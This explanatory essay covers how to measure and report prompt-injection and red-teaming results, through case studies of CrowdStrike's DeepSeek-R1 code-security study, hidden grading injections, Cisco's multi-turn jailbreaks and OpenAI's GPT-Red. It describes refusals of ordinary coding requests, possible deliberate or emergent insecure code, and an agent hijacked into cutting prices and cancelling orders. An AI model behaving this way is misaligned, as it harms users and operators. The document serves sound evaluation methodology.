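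Evidence on statistical tests is older and less exact. Chandrahas cites a 2018 survey of computational linguistics papers, in which Dror and colleagues found that researchers routinely ignored or misapplied significance tests. Chandrahas also reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on MMLU's 14,042 questions and, after correcting for all 36 possible comparisons, found that 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours in the ranking weren't significant. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas couldn't compare the models question by question. A paired test of that kind might have shown some of those three gaps to be significant.

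Chouldechova and colleagues found, without giving a count, that red-teaming papers often defined attack success rates ambiguously and left the calculation out of their published code.

### A minimum report

A report should name the exact model version, the provider that served it and the dates of the runs. The International Network warns that two providers can get different results from the same model if one uses a different context length or stores the model's numbers less precisely. The report should also give settings such as the temperature, reasoning effort, output limit, system prompt and tools. It should list any safety filters, because a filter that removes the injection before the model reads it would make the model look robust.

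Readers also need to know where the tasks came from and how the team chose them. If the team kept only tasks that the model had already solved, the report should make clear whether the clean baseline came from new runs. The report should give results for every condition the team ran, along with the length and position of any added text. Otherwise, a team could leave out a control text that did as much damage as the injection.

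A report should give the number of runs per task as well as the total. A hundred runs in each condition could be 100 tasks run once or five tasks run 20 times. Suppose the true loss has a standard deviation of 20 points between tasks, and the two within-task variances add up to 0.35, as in the earlier examples. The standard error for a claim about tasks in general is then about 6 points with 100 tasks and 11 points with five.

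The team should report the number of refusals, unreadable outputs and excluded runs separately for each condition, and explain how it scored them. If it excluded ten injected runs for technical errors and no clean ones, the injection may have caused the errors. If errors were equally likely in both conditions, a split this uneven would occur in only about one in 500 studies.

The report should give the judge's error rates in each condition and the number of human labels used to estimate them. It should also state whether each percentage is a share of runs or an at-least-one-of-K rate, and give K for every condition.

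The main result should be the absolute loss in percentage points, with its confidence interval and the clean and injected rates. If good outputs fall from 80% to 68%, the loss is 12 points. The same change is also a 15% fall in good outputs and a 60% rise in bad ones, so a reader who sees only "60%" can't work out the loss.

The report should state how many injections, settings and judges the team tried, including those it dropped, so that readers can assess how far selection inflated the result. It should also name the model the team used to develop the injection, because text tuned on the tested model may do less harm to other models. The stopping rule is more credible if the team preregistered it by recording it before collecting any data.

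A table with one row per run lets readers check most of the calculations. Chandrahas's library uses columns for the item, model, score and repeat number. An injection study would add columns for the condition, the injection, the time, and whether the model refused. *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a rigorous science of evaluation depends on such detail.

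Without detailed results, later researchers often can't correct a flawed comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments partly because the existing logs weren't detailed enough. Nobody can work out the exact p-value for He and colleagues' comparison of two defences, because their paper gives only the totals.

### A model results paragraph

Case A in the 20-task example had a loss of 12 points, spread over many tasks. A team could report it as follows. The product, control results and other test details are invented.

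> The red team tested Assistant 2.3 (the version of 14 August 2026) through its developer's own service from 1 to 3 September 2026, at temperature 0.7, with the default system prompt, output limit and safety filters. It drew 20 tasks at random from 400 customer requests and ran each one five times clean, five times with a control text and five times with the injection, in shuffled order. Both added texts were 60 words long and came at the end of a retrieved document. The team had chosen the injection from six candidates, using other tasks and the same model, and had fixed the number of runs in advance. A program compared each output with a stored answer. Two people who didn't know the conditions checked all 300 scores and agreed with every one. The output was good in 80 of 100 clean runs, 79 of 100 control runs and 68 of 100 injected runs. The injection lowered the share of good outputs by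 12 percentage points compared with clean runs (95% confidence interval 3 to 21; sign-flip test, p = 0.016) and by 11 points compared with the control text (2 to 20). The intervals treat the 20 tasks as a sample of similar customer requests. Nine tasks got worse with the injection, ten stayed the same and one improved. No task lost more than three of its five good outputs. The model refused only in two injected runs, which the team counted as failures. It carried out the injected instruction in four runs. The team excluded no runs. A table of all 300 runs accompanies this report.

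The team makes no claim about other injections, because it measured only one. It also doesn't claim that the control text was harmless, because showing that would take an equivalence test on many more tasks.

If the team had published only "68% under attack", readers couldn't have told whether 68% of the outputs were good or 68% of the attacks succeeded. Even if they knew it meant good outputs, they would also need the rate without attacks to work out the loss, which would be 27 points if that rate was 95% and zero if it was 68%.

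Readers also wouldn't know how precise the figure is. If 25 tasks are run once each and 17 outputs are good, the rate is 68% and the Wilson interval runs from 48% to 83%. With 1,000 tasks and the same rate, the interval runs from about 65% to 71%. A rate of 68% is also consistent with Case B, in which two tasks failed completely and most of the others didn't change.

The scoring rules could also change what the number means. If the model refused 25 of 100 runs and the team left those out, 51 good outputs among the other 75 would give a score of 68%, although users got a good answer only 51% of the time. If the team counted a task as solved when any of five runs succeeded, a model with a 20% chance of success on each run would score about 67%.

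Selection is just as hard to detect. In the earlier example, where harmless injections leave the success rate at 80%, a single injection tested on 100 runs would score 68% or lower about 0.3% of the time, but the worst of 20 would do so about 6% of the time.

### Publishing or withholding the injections

Other researchers need the injected text to repeat a test exactly and to check whether the text fits the team's description. An earlier study had published all 160 of its supposedly harmful requests, so Chouldechova and colleagues could show that many were nearly harmless.

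If a report publishes an injection that makes an agent send money to a stranger, attackers can use it too. Publication can also make the test less reliable, because the text may end up in the training data of later models. Those models might then resist the published injections much better than new ones.

Injected text that is merely irrelevant is of little use to an attacker, so the team can usually publish it in full. The team can also keep a second, similar set private. If a later model loses much less quality on the published set than on the private one, it may have been trained on the published text.

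For sensitive material, McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving the details out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that party. For an injection test, the statement should explain what the third party did, since reading the logs is a weaker check than rerunning the test. Readers still have to trust the third party, and other researchers can't try the injection on other models.

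A team can also give the injected text only to researchers who apply for access, or delay publication until the developer has fixed the weakness. If it must keep the text private, it can still publish the control texts, the scoring code, the scores of every run, and each injection's length, position and general strategy. A reader could use the scores to recalculate the 12-point loss and its interval, but couldn't judge whether the control text was a fair match for the injection. The team should check the model's outputs before releasing them, because they may quote the injection.

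Alternatively, an independent tester could hold the material and run every product on it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that process images and text. A similar service for injections could compare products without releasing the attacks, but developers would need more than a score to fix the weaknesses.

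Safety can justify withholding an injection's wording, but it is rarely a reason to leave out the clean baseline, the number of injections tried or the confidence interval, because these are of little use to an attacker.

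## How the results are presented as evidence of vulnerability

People can draw a stronger conclusion than a report's figures support, even when the report is complete. "Vulnerable" may mean that a model failed once, that it fails often, or that a criminal could profit from its failures, and each claim needs different evidence.

### Five claims about vulnerability

Chouldechova and colleagues divide statements about test results into three kinds. A descriptive claim summarises the outputs the testers collected. An inferential claim generalises from those outputs to unseen ones. An evaluative claim is a judgement, for example that a system is unsafe. They draw an analogy with a drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the usual one. The percentages describe the patients in the trial. Expecting a similar gap among other patients is an inference,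 and calling the new treatment superior is an evaluation, because that judgement also depends on its cost and side effects.

Claims about injected content can be sorted in the same way:

| Claim | Kind | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| It happened once | Descriptive | The input, the output, the settings, and a check that the output really is a failure |
| It happens at this rate on these tasks | Inferential | Repeated runs with and without the injection, and a confidence interval |
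| It happens generally | Inferential | A representative sample of tasks and, if the claim covers them, of injections |
| This system is worse than that one | Inferential and evaluative | The same tasks, attacks and counting rule for both, and a judge equally accurate on both |
| An attacker can exploit it to cause harm | Evaluative | A way to insert the text, a harmful result, and proof that other defences don't prevent it |

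One documented output is enough to show that a failure happened, but not that the injection caused it. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and consider it valuable because it can reveal problems nobody had thought to look for.

Most published failure rates are meant as predictions about further runs, even when they come without an uncertainty interval. "It fails 27% of the time on these tasks" is a prediction of this kind, whereas "it failed in 27% of these runs" only describes the runs already completed.

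The claim about harm depends least on how often injections succeed. A model that follows 80% of injections may be harmless if it can only write summaries that a person then checks, while a rate of 1% may be intolerable for an agent that can transfer money. The definition of failure also matters. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting any response that contains the word "hibiscus" as undesirable. A team could measure that rate very precisely without learning anything about safety.

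### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1

A study of insecure code shows how one result can end up supporting all five claims. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. It ran the openly released model directly so that filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't affect the results.

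CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The plain system prompt described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. To make other versions, CrowdStrike added phrases that were unnecessary for the task, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Tibet". The model attempted every task five times with each of the 121 system prompts, including the plain one, for a total of 30,250 responses. Another language model scored the security of the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

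With no trigger words, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. When the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, and writes in its opening summary that the likelihood rises "by up to 50%".

The share of responses containing vulnerable programs rises from 19% to 27.2%. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or about eight more vulnerable programs per hundred requests, and a 43% increase relative to the baseline. The same change is also a 10% fall in the share of responses without such flaws, from 81% to 72.8%.

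CrowdStrike says that several phrases had statistically significant effects, but it doesn't name the test or publish the number of responses behind each percentage. A reader can still make a rough calculation. Fifty tasks with five runs each would give 250 responses per version, and 27.2% of 250 is exactly 68. If both percentages rest on 250 independent responses, the standard error of the difference is

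$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19\times0.81}{250}+\frac{0.272\times0.728}{250}}\approx0.038$$

The 95% interval then runs from about 1 to 16 points, and the p-value is about 0.03 before any correction for the 120 possible comparisons with the baseline. The strictest correction would require a p-value below about 0.0004. The responses also come from only 50 tasks, so the real interval could be narrower or wider, depending on how the extra failures were spread across the tasks.

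All of this concerns one version of the prompt, though CrowdStrike seems to have had much more data on Tibet. Its list contains 12 general descriptions of the client, 13 named organisations and 9 geopolitical phrases, counting "none" as both a description and a phrase. The total of 121 versions fits if CrowdStrike combined each general description with every geopolitical phrase and used the named organisations alone, since 12 × 9 + 13 = 121. In that case, 12 versions mentioned Tibet and 12 mentioned the USA, with 3,000 responses in each group. The difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 1 point if the responses were independent. This comparison would also provide much more evidence about Tibet than the single version for which CrowdStrike gives a rate.

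### How much of the rise is due to Tibet

The phrase in that version also mentions an industrial control system, which might affect the code by itself. CrowdStrike's November post doesn't give the rate for that description alone, but the Washington Post had reported some of the results in September. Its article, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, says 22.8% of responses contained flaws when the request was for an industrial control system with no political reference.

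If that figure comes from the same data, the description of the system accounts for 3.8 of the 8.2 points, and "based in Tibet" adds only 4.4. With 250 responses in each group, those 4.4 points are the difference between 68 vulnerable programs and 57. The difference has a p-value of about 0.26 and a 95% interval of about −3 to 12 points. So the published example, taken alone, is weak evidence that the mention of Tibet made the code less secure.

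CrowdStrike argues that the added phrases were all irrelevant to the tasks, so without bias they should have had no effect. This standard is too strict, because harmless edits also change a model's answers. Comparing the results with those for a control text, such as the same sentence ending "based in the USA", is more useful, and CrowdStrike apparently did this.

CrowdStrike also shows a pair of outputs from prompts asking for a program to handle PayPal notifications. With no added phrase, the model wrote secure code. When the prompt said the client was a financial institution based in Tibet, the model wrote passwords or keys directly into the code and produced invalid PHP. The pair establishes that the failure happened. But if both prompts led to vulnerable code 19% of the time, 15% of such pairs would still have a secure output followed by a vulnerable one.

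Other results make a real effect more plausible. CrowdStrike reports less secure code for Falun Gong and Uyghurs as well as Tibet. A smaller model showed the same biases, often more strongly. These results aren't fully independent, because every trigger was compared with the same baseline and the smaller model was trained on R1's outputs. If the baseline were low by chance, all the triggers would look harmful. A low baseline can't explain differences between places, though, and Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that the most secure code in the tests was for American clients.

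It seems more likely than not that some political phrases made R1's code less secure, but the published figures don't show by how much.

### Errors by the judge and refusals

One person at CrowdStrike checked the judge by scoring 85 randomly chosen responses. The judge correctly identified whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of them, which must be 77 of the 85. The 95% interval for its accuracy is roughly 83% to 95%.

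This check can't show whether the judge was equally accurate with and without the political phrases. If CrowdStrike drew the 85 responses evenly from all 121 versions, each version, including the Tibet example, supplied fewer than one on average. If the judge wrongly flagged an additional 10% of the secure programs in the Tibet version, it would create a false rise of about 8 points, because 81% of the programs are secure.

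The judge's F1 score raises another doubt. F1 combines the share of flagged programs that were vulnerable with the share of vulnerable programs that were flagged, and CrowdStrike reports it as 0.89. With eight errors in 85 responses, that score implies that the human found 31 to 42 of the responses vulnerable, or 36% to 49%, far above the 19% and 27.2% in the main results. The check may have included less secure models or used a lower threshold for "vulnerable". In either case, it wouldn't measure the judge's accuracy on the main results.

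R1 refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong and, according to the Post, 61% of those for the Islamic State. CrowdStrike doesn't explain whether it included refusals in the denominator when calculating rates of flawed code. The Post's rate for an Islamic State control system was 42.1%, which can't be a whole number of responses out of 250, so it probably excludes refusals. If it does, and R1 refused some kinds of task more than others, the tasks it answered may differ from those in the baseline.

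The refusals are themselves a loss of quality for the user, and a much larger one than 8 points. This finding is better supported than the one that made the headlines, because a refusal rate of 45% over what were probably thousands of requests can't be chance, and refusals are easy to recognise. CrowdStrike says that Western models almost always wrote code for Falun Gong. R1's visible reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the code before the final answer declined the request.

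Neither result shows that an attacker can exploit the model. The political phrases were in the system prompt, which a product's operator normally writes, and CrowdStrike didn't test whether an outsider could insert them. To cause harm, an attacker would have to find a flaw in code that someone had deployed without fixing it. If 27 of 100 programs are vulnerable with the phrase, about 19 would have been vulnerable without it, so a company using R1 would need to review the code it generates in either case.

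### An unsuccessful replication

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a forum post by gersonkroiz, describes how researchers in the MATS training programme tried to repeat CrowdStrike's study. They compared two of its triggers with a control on 20 tasks, with five runs per task, and saw no noticeable differences. Replacing the five-point score with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws didn't change this. They then ran the triggers and the control on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a public test that analyses code with a program instead of a model judge, and again saw no noticeable difference.

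The attempt only slightly weakens confidence in the effect. With 100 independent runs per condition, a study would have had about a 28% chance of detecting the rise from 19% to 27.2%. With 282 runs per condition, the chance would have been about 64%, if CyberSecEval had the same rates. An 80% chance would require about 410 runs per condition.

The researchers also measured something different from what CrowdStrike measured. In their first experiment, they counted scores of 3 and above as vulnerable, and the model's code met that threshold 85% of the time with no trigger. A relative rise of 43% from that baseline is impossible because it would take the rate above 100%. In the discussion below the post, a web developer first suspected a problem with the tasks or the grader, then read the responses and agreed that they were wildly insecure.

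CrowdStrike's 45% refusal rate is harder to reconcile with the results from gersonkroiz and colleagues. They gave R1 a set of software problems and told it that it worked for a company promoting Falun Gong's ideology. R1 solved the problems normally and began to refuse only when they added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group". The refusal rate may therefore depend on the type of task or the exact wording of the prompt, even if 45% is accurate for the prompts CrowdStrike used.

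The researchers note that they have no security background and that CrowdStrike's post omits many details of the experiment. An exact replication would need the original tasks and the judge's instructions.

### How the figure changed in the press

The first reports came from the Washington Post's September article. A Tom's Hardware headline said that DeepSeek's code for the Islamic State, Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan had "nearly twice as many flaws". The share of flawed responses nearly doubled only for the Islamic State, from 22.8% to 42.1%. The Post had said that code for the other three was "somewhat more apt" to be of low quality. The percentages also don't measure the number of flaws, since one response can contain several.

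The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* gave about 23% as the rate for "standard responses", but that was the rate for requests involving industrial control systems, which the Post described as the riskiest type.

When CrowdStrike published its own account in November, The Hacker News repeated the "up to 50%" figure but also gave both rates and quoted CrowdStrike's warning that the model doesn't write insecure code every time a trigger appears. VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek "injects 50% more security bugs" and that it was "weaponizing" Chinese regulation. It also said the flaws disappeared when CrowdStrike asked for the same app in a neutral setting. CrowdStrike had written that its neutral example, a football fan club website, had some flaws too, though far less severe ones. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* later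 reported a 50% increase, omitting "up to".

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, went further than CrowdStrike in *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), which raised the possibility of intent in its headline and urged Congress to keep Chinese models off government devices and critical infrastructure. CrowdStrike had called it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models to write insecure code. It favoured emergent misalignment as an explanation, in which training a model on one narrow thing produces bad behaviour elsewhere. For example, training the model to view Falun Gong negatively might have made its code for Falun Gong worse as a side effect.

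Deliberate sabotage, emergent misalignment and poor training data could all produce a difference in error rates, so the difference alone can't show which was the cause. Evidence of intent would have to come from DeepSeek's training methods or internal documents. A rise of 8 points in one configuration adds little to the case for keeping foreign models out of power stations, though there may be good reasons to do so.

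### Relative and absolute effects

CrowdStrike's 43% and 8.2 points are both correct descriptions of the same two rates. They lead to different impressions because a relative change depends heavily on the baseline. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), which tested whether text in code comments could make models write insecure programs, gives both kinds of figure with confidence intervals. It used 700 outputs per condition for each model. These are the results for two versions of DeepSeek-Coder, with the second baseline calculated from the other figures:

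| Model | Ordinary tasks | With the attack | Absolute rise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.7% | 87.7% | 83 points | 18.6 |
| Instruct | 3.0% | 85.0% | 82 points | 28.3 |

The attack affects the Instruct version much more when measured by the ratio, but the absolute rise is about the same for both versions, and the Instruct version writes vulnerable code slightly less often under attack. The ratios differ because of a baseline gap of 1.7 percentage points, or about 12 outputs out of 700.

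Absolute differences are usually more useful for a decision, because they show how many more failures to expect. If a company makes 10,000 requests, a rise from 19% to 27.2% means 820 more vulnerable programs, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% means only ten more, even though the relative increase is 43% in the first case and 100% in the second. A ratio can still help someone apply a result to a setting with a different baseline, but only if the ratio stays roughly constant, which the researcher has to check.

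### A significant effect that is called negligible

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School described their result with more restraint than CrowdStrike. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hidden instructions could make a model give higher grades to 72 student essays and 72 longer research papers. The grader awarded 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five criteria, for a maximum of 10.

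Each paper was graded under seven conditions. One had no injection, and the other six had a one-sentence or paragraph-long instruction to award full marks, placed at the beginning, middle or end. With ten runs of every combination, each model configuration produced about 10,000 grades.

Averaged over Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, the injections raised grades by about 2.6 percentage points, or roughly a quarter of a mark out of ten. The increase was statistically significant, since with tens of thousands of grades even a tiny difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Wanjura and colleagues nevertheless call it negligible for most grading purposes.

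Whether a rise in marks is "negligible" also depends on how the extra marks are distributed. An average rise of a quarter of a mark could mean that one paper in four gains a mark, which few teachers would notice. It could also mean that one in twenty gains five marks, which would matter a great deal if the grades decided who won a scholarship.

The average conceals large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.5's grades hardly changed. Gemini 3 Pro's grades for the longer papers rose by more than 10 points when the paragraph-long injection came at the beginning or in the middle, but not when it came at the end. Grades from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, rose by almost 20 points on average. It is fair to summarize the study as showing that frontier models largely resist simple injections, but a university using Gemini 3 Pro to grade long papers would need the figure for that model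 and paper length. Wanjura and colleagues tested only simple injections and warn that better ones might have larger effects.

The study measures how far the injection distorts the grades, not how much less accurate it makes them. Measuring accuracy would require a correct grade for each paper, for example from several experienced teachers. If a model normally grades too harshly, an injection that adds half a mark could bring its grades closer to the teachers'. The grades would still be unfair, because only the papers with hidden instructions would benefit. The result also lies between hijacking and quality loss as defined earlier, since a grader that adds one mark has only partly followed the order to award full marks.

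### Claims by Cisco and OpenAI

In May, Conley and Chang (2026) reported in *Proprietary Problems* that leading models "collapse under iterative pressure". They work for Cisco, which runs a public ranking of models and sells a product for protecting AI systems, so it benefits if buyers believe that models need outside protection. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) described GPT-5.6 Sol as the company's most robust model yet against prompt injection. OpenAI benefits if buyers believe that its model is safe. These interests are a reason to examine how each company got from its figures to its claim, though they don't make either result wrong.

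Conley and Chang tested 15 models from five companies. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and about 466 attacks in longer conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the model's answers. Most of the attacks were attempts to get forbidden content, so the results don't measure quality loss and mostly don't involve text from third parties. In the conversations, between 7.89% and 88.30% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with single prompts and 24.68% of the time in conversations, which Conley and Chang call a ninefold increase.

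The jump in rates from single prompts to conversations doesn't measure the effect of conversation alone, because the two used separate sets of attacks. Conley and Chang describe their method as comparative, not causal. Three Amazon models had rates 26 to 35 points lower in conversations than with single prompts.

The confidence intervals treat each attack as independent, but there were almost five attacks per conversation. For GPT-5.4, 466 independent attacks would give an interval of about 4 points either side of 24.68%. If all the attacks in a conversation tended to succeed or fail together, the real sample would be about 97 conversations, and the interval would be almost 9 points either side. The gaps between the best and worst models are far too large for this to matter, but many of the middle ranks are uncertain.

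The comparison of Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode on and off stands out as well designed because both configurations faced the same tests. The success rate in conversations was 88.30% with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on, which supports a claim that one configuration is worse than the other under these attacks.

Conley and Chang warn readers not to treat the rates as estimates of real-world prevalence. They chose many of the prompts because these were known to work, and they tested models without the filters and instructions of a finished product. Cisco's blog post about the report has the heading "No Frontier Model Is Immune from Multi-Turn Attacks", which is true of the tests, though one successful attack on each model is enough to make it true. The post then concludes that none of the models "can be characterized as safe under iterative attack", a judgment that depends on how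 much failure is acceptable for a given use.

Chang argued in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that real attackers don't stop at the first refusal, and that product filters reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Both points are reasonable, but Cisco would have to attack a product to show how much risk remains in it.

OpenAI trained an attacking model called GPT-Red, used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, and then measured how often attacks on its own models still worked. GPT-5.6 Sol had "6x fewer failures" on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection than OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI's post doesn't give the two failure rates, so the ratio could describe a fall from 60% to 10%, which would leave a serious problem, or one from 0.6% to 0.1%. The Hacker News (2026) repeated the ratio and named GPT-5.5 as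 the earlier model, but left out the word "hardest".

OpenAI gives an absolute rate for another test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05%, or one in 2,000, of GPT-Red's direct injections. At that rate, someone making 2,000 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. The model had trained against GPT-Red, which makes the test easier than one with an unfamiliar attacker, even though OpenAI used settings it had held back from training. For an older type of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, OpenAI says only that the success rate has fallen from over 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10% now.

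OpenAI also rightly checked whether the model had become safer only by refusing more or doing less. It reports that normal capabilities were unaffected, but the post gives no figures, so readers can't tell how large a loss the test could have missed.

The paper's most direct evidence of possible harm comes from GPT-Red's attack on an AI agent, made by Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red first practised on a simulated copy, where it could see the agent's actions, and then attacked the real one. It got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The attack worked on a system in actual use and the damage was clear, so no success rate is needed to show that this agent was exploitable. The result doesn't show how easily an attacker without a simulated copy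 could have done the same.

Cisco's 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol can't be used to measure progress between the two models, because the attacks and the attackers' goals were different. An independent tester could measure that progress by running both sets of attacks on both models with the same judge.

### Failures that happen only sometimes

Companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, must decide how to treat attacks that work only some of the time. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers third-party text that hijacks a user's agent or leaks the user's data, but only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* adds that issues must be consistently reproducible and that researchers may attack only their own test accounts.

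A threshold like this saves staff from spending time on reports they can't confirm, but attacks that fall below it can still be dangerous. An injection that works 10% of the time wouldn't qualify, yet on a page that 1,000 users' agents visited, it would hijack about 100 of them.

Applying the rule also takes more runs than it might seem. If an attack succeeds in five of ten attempts, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from 24% to 76%. An attack with a true rate of 40% would reach five successes in ten attempts about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would get fewer than five about 17% of the time. Luck could therefore decide whether a researcher whose attack is near the threshold gets paid.

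Other bounties require an attack to work on several tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all ten of the program's questions about biological and chemical dangers. The first team to get all ten answers using several prompts could get $10,000. Succeeding on every question is much harder than succeeding on at least one. A prompt that worked on each question 90% of the time, independently, would work on all ten in a single pass only 35% of the time. The rule rewards evidence that an attack is general, and a prompt that reliably gets an answer to only one question would at most earn a smaller, discretionary award.

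Public lists of software flaws, such as the CVE catalogue, don't appear to set a minimum success rate for attacks on language models. They already include intermittent flaws, such as bugs that make an ordinary program fail only when two operations happen in a certain order. An engineer can often find the line of code that causes such a bug and explain why the failure is intermittent. With a language model there is usually no such line, so the evidence of a vulnerability depends more on the measured success rate.

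Rules about reproducing a failure suit hijacking better than quality loss. A single insecure output can't reproduce CrowdStrike's result, because the model also writes insecure code without the trigger. A reproduction has to show the difference between the rates of insecure code with and without the trigger. Someone reporting a quality loss would need to supply the tasks, the control text and the scoring program, and the company receiving the report would have to repeat the whole comparison with enough runs to detect a loss of the reported size.
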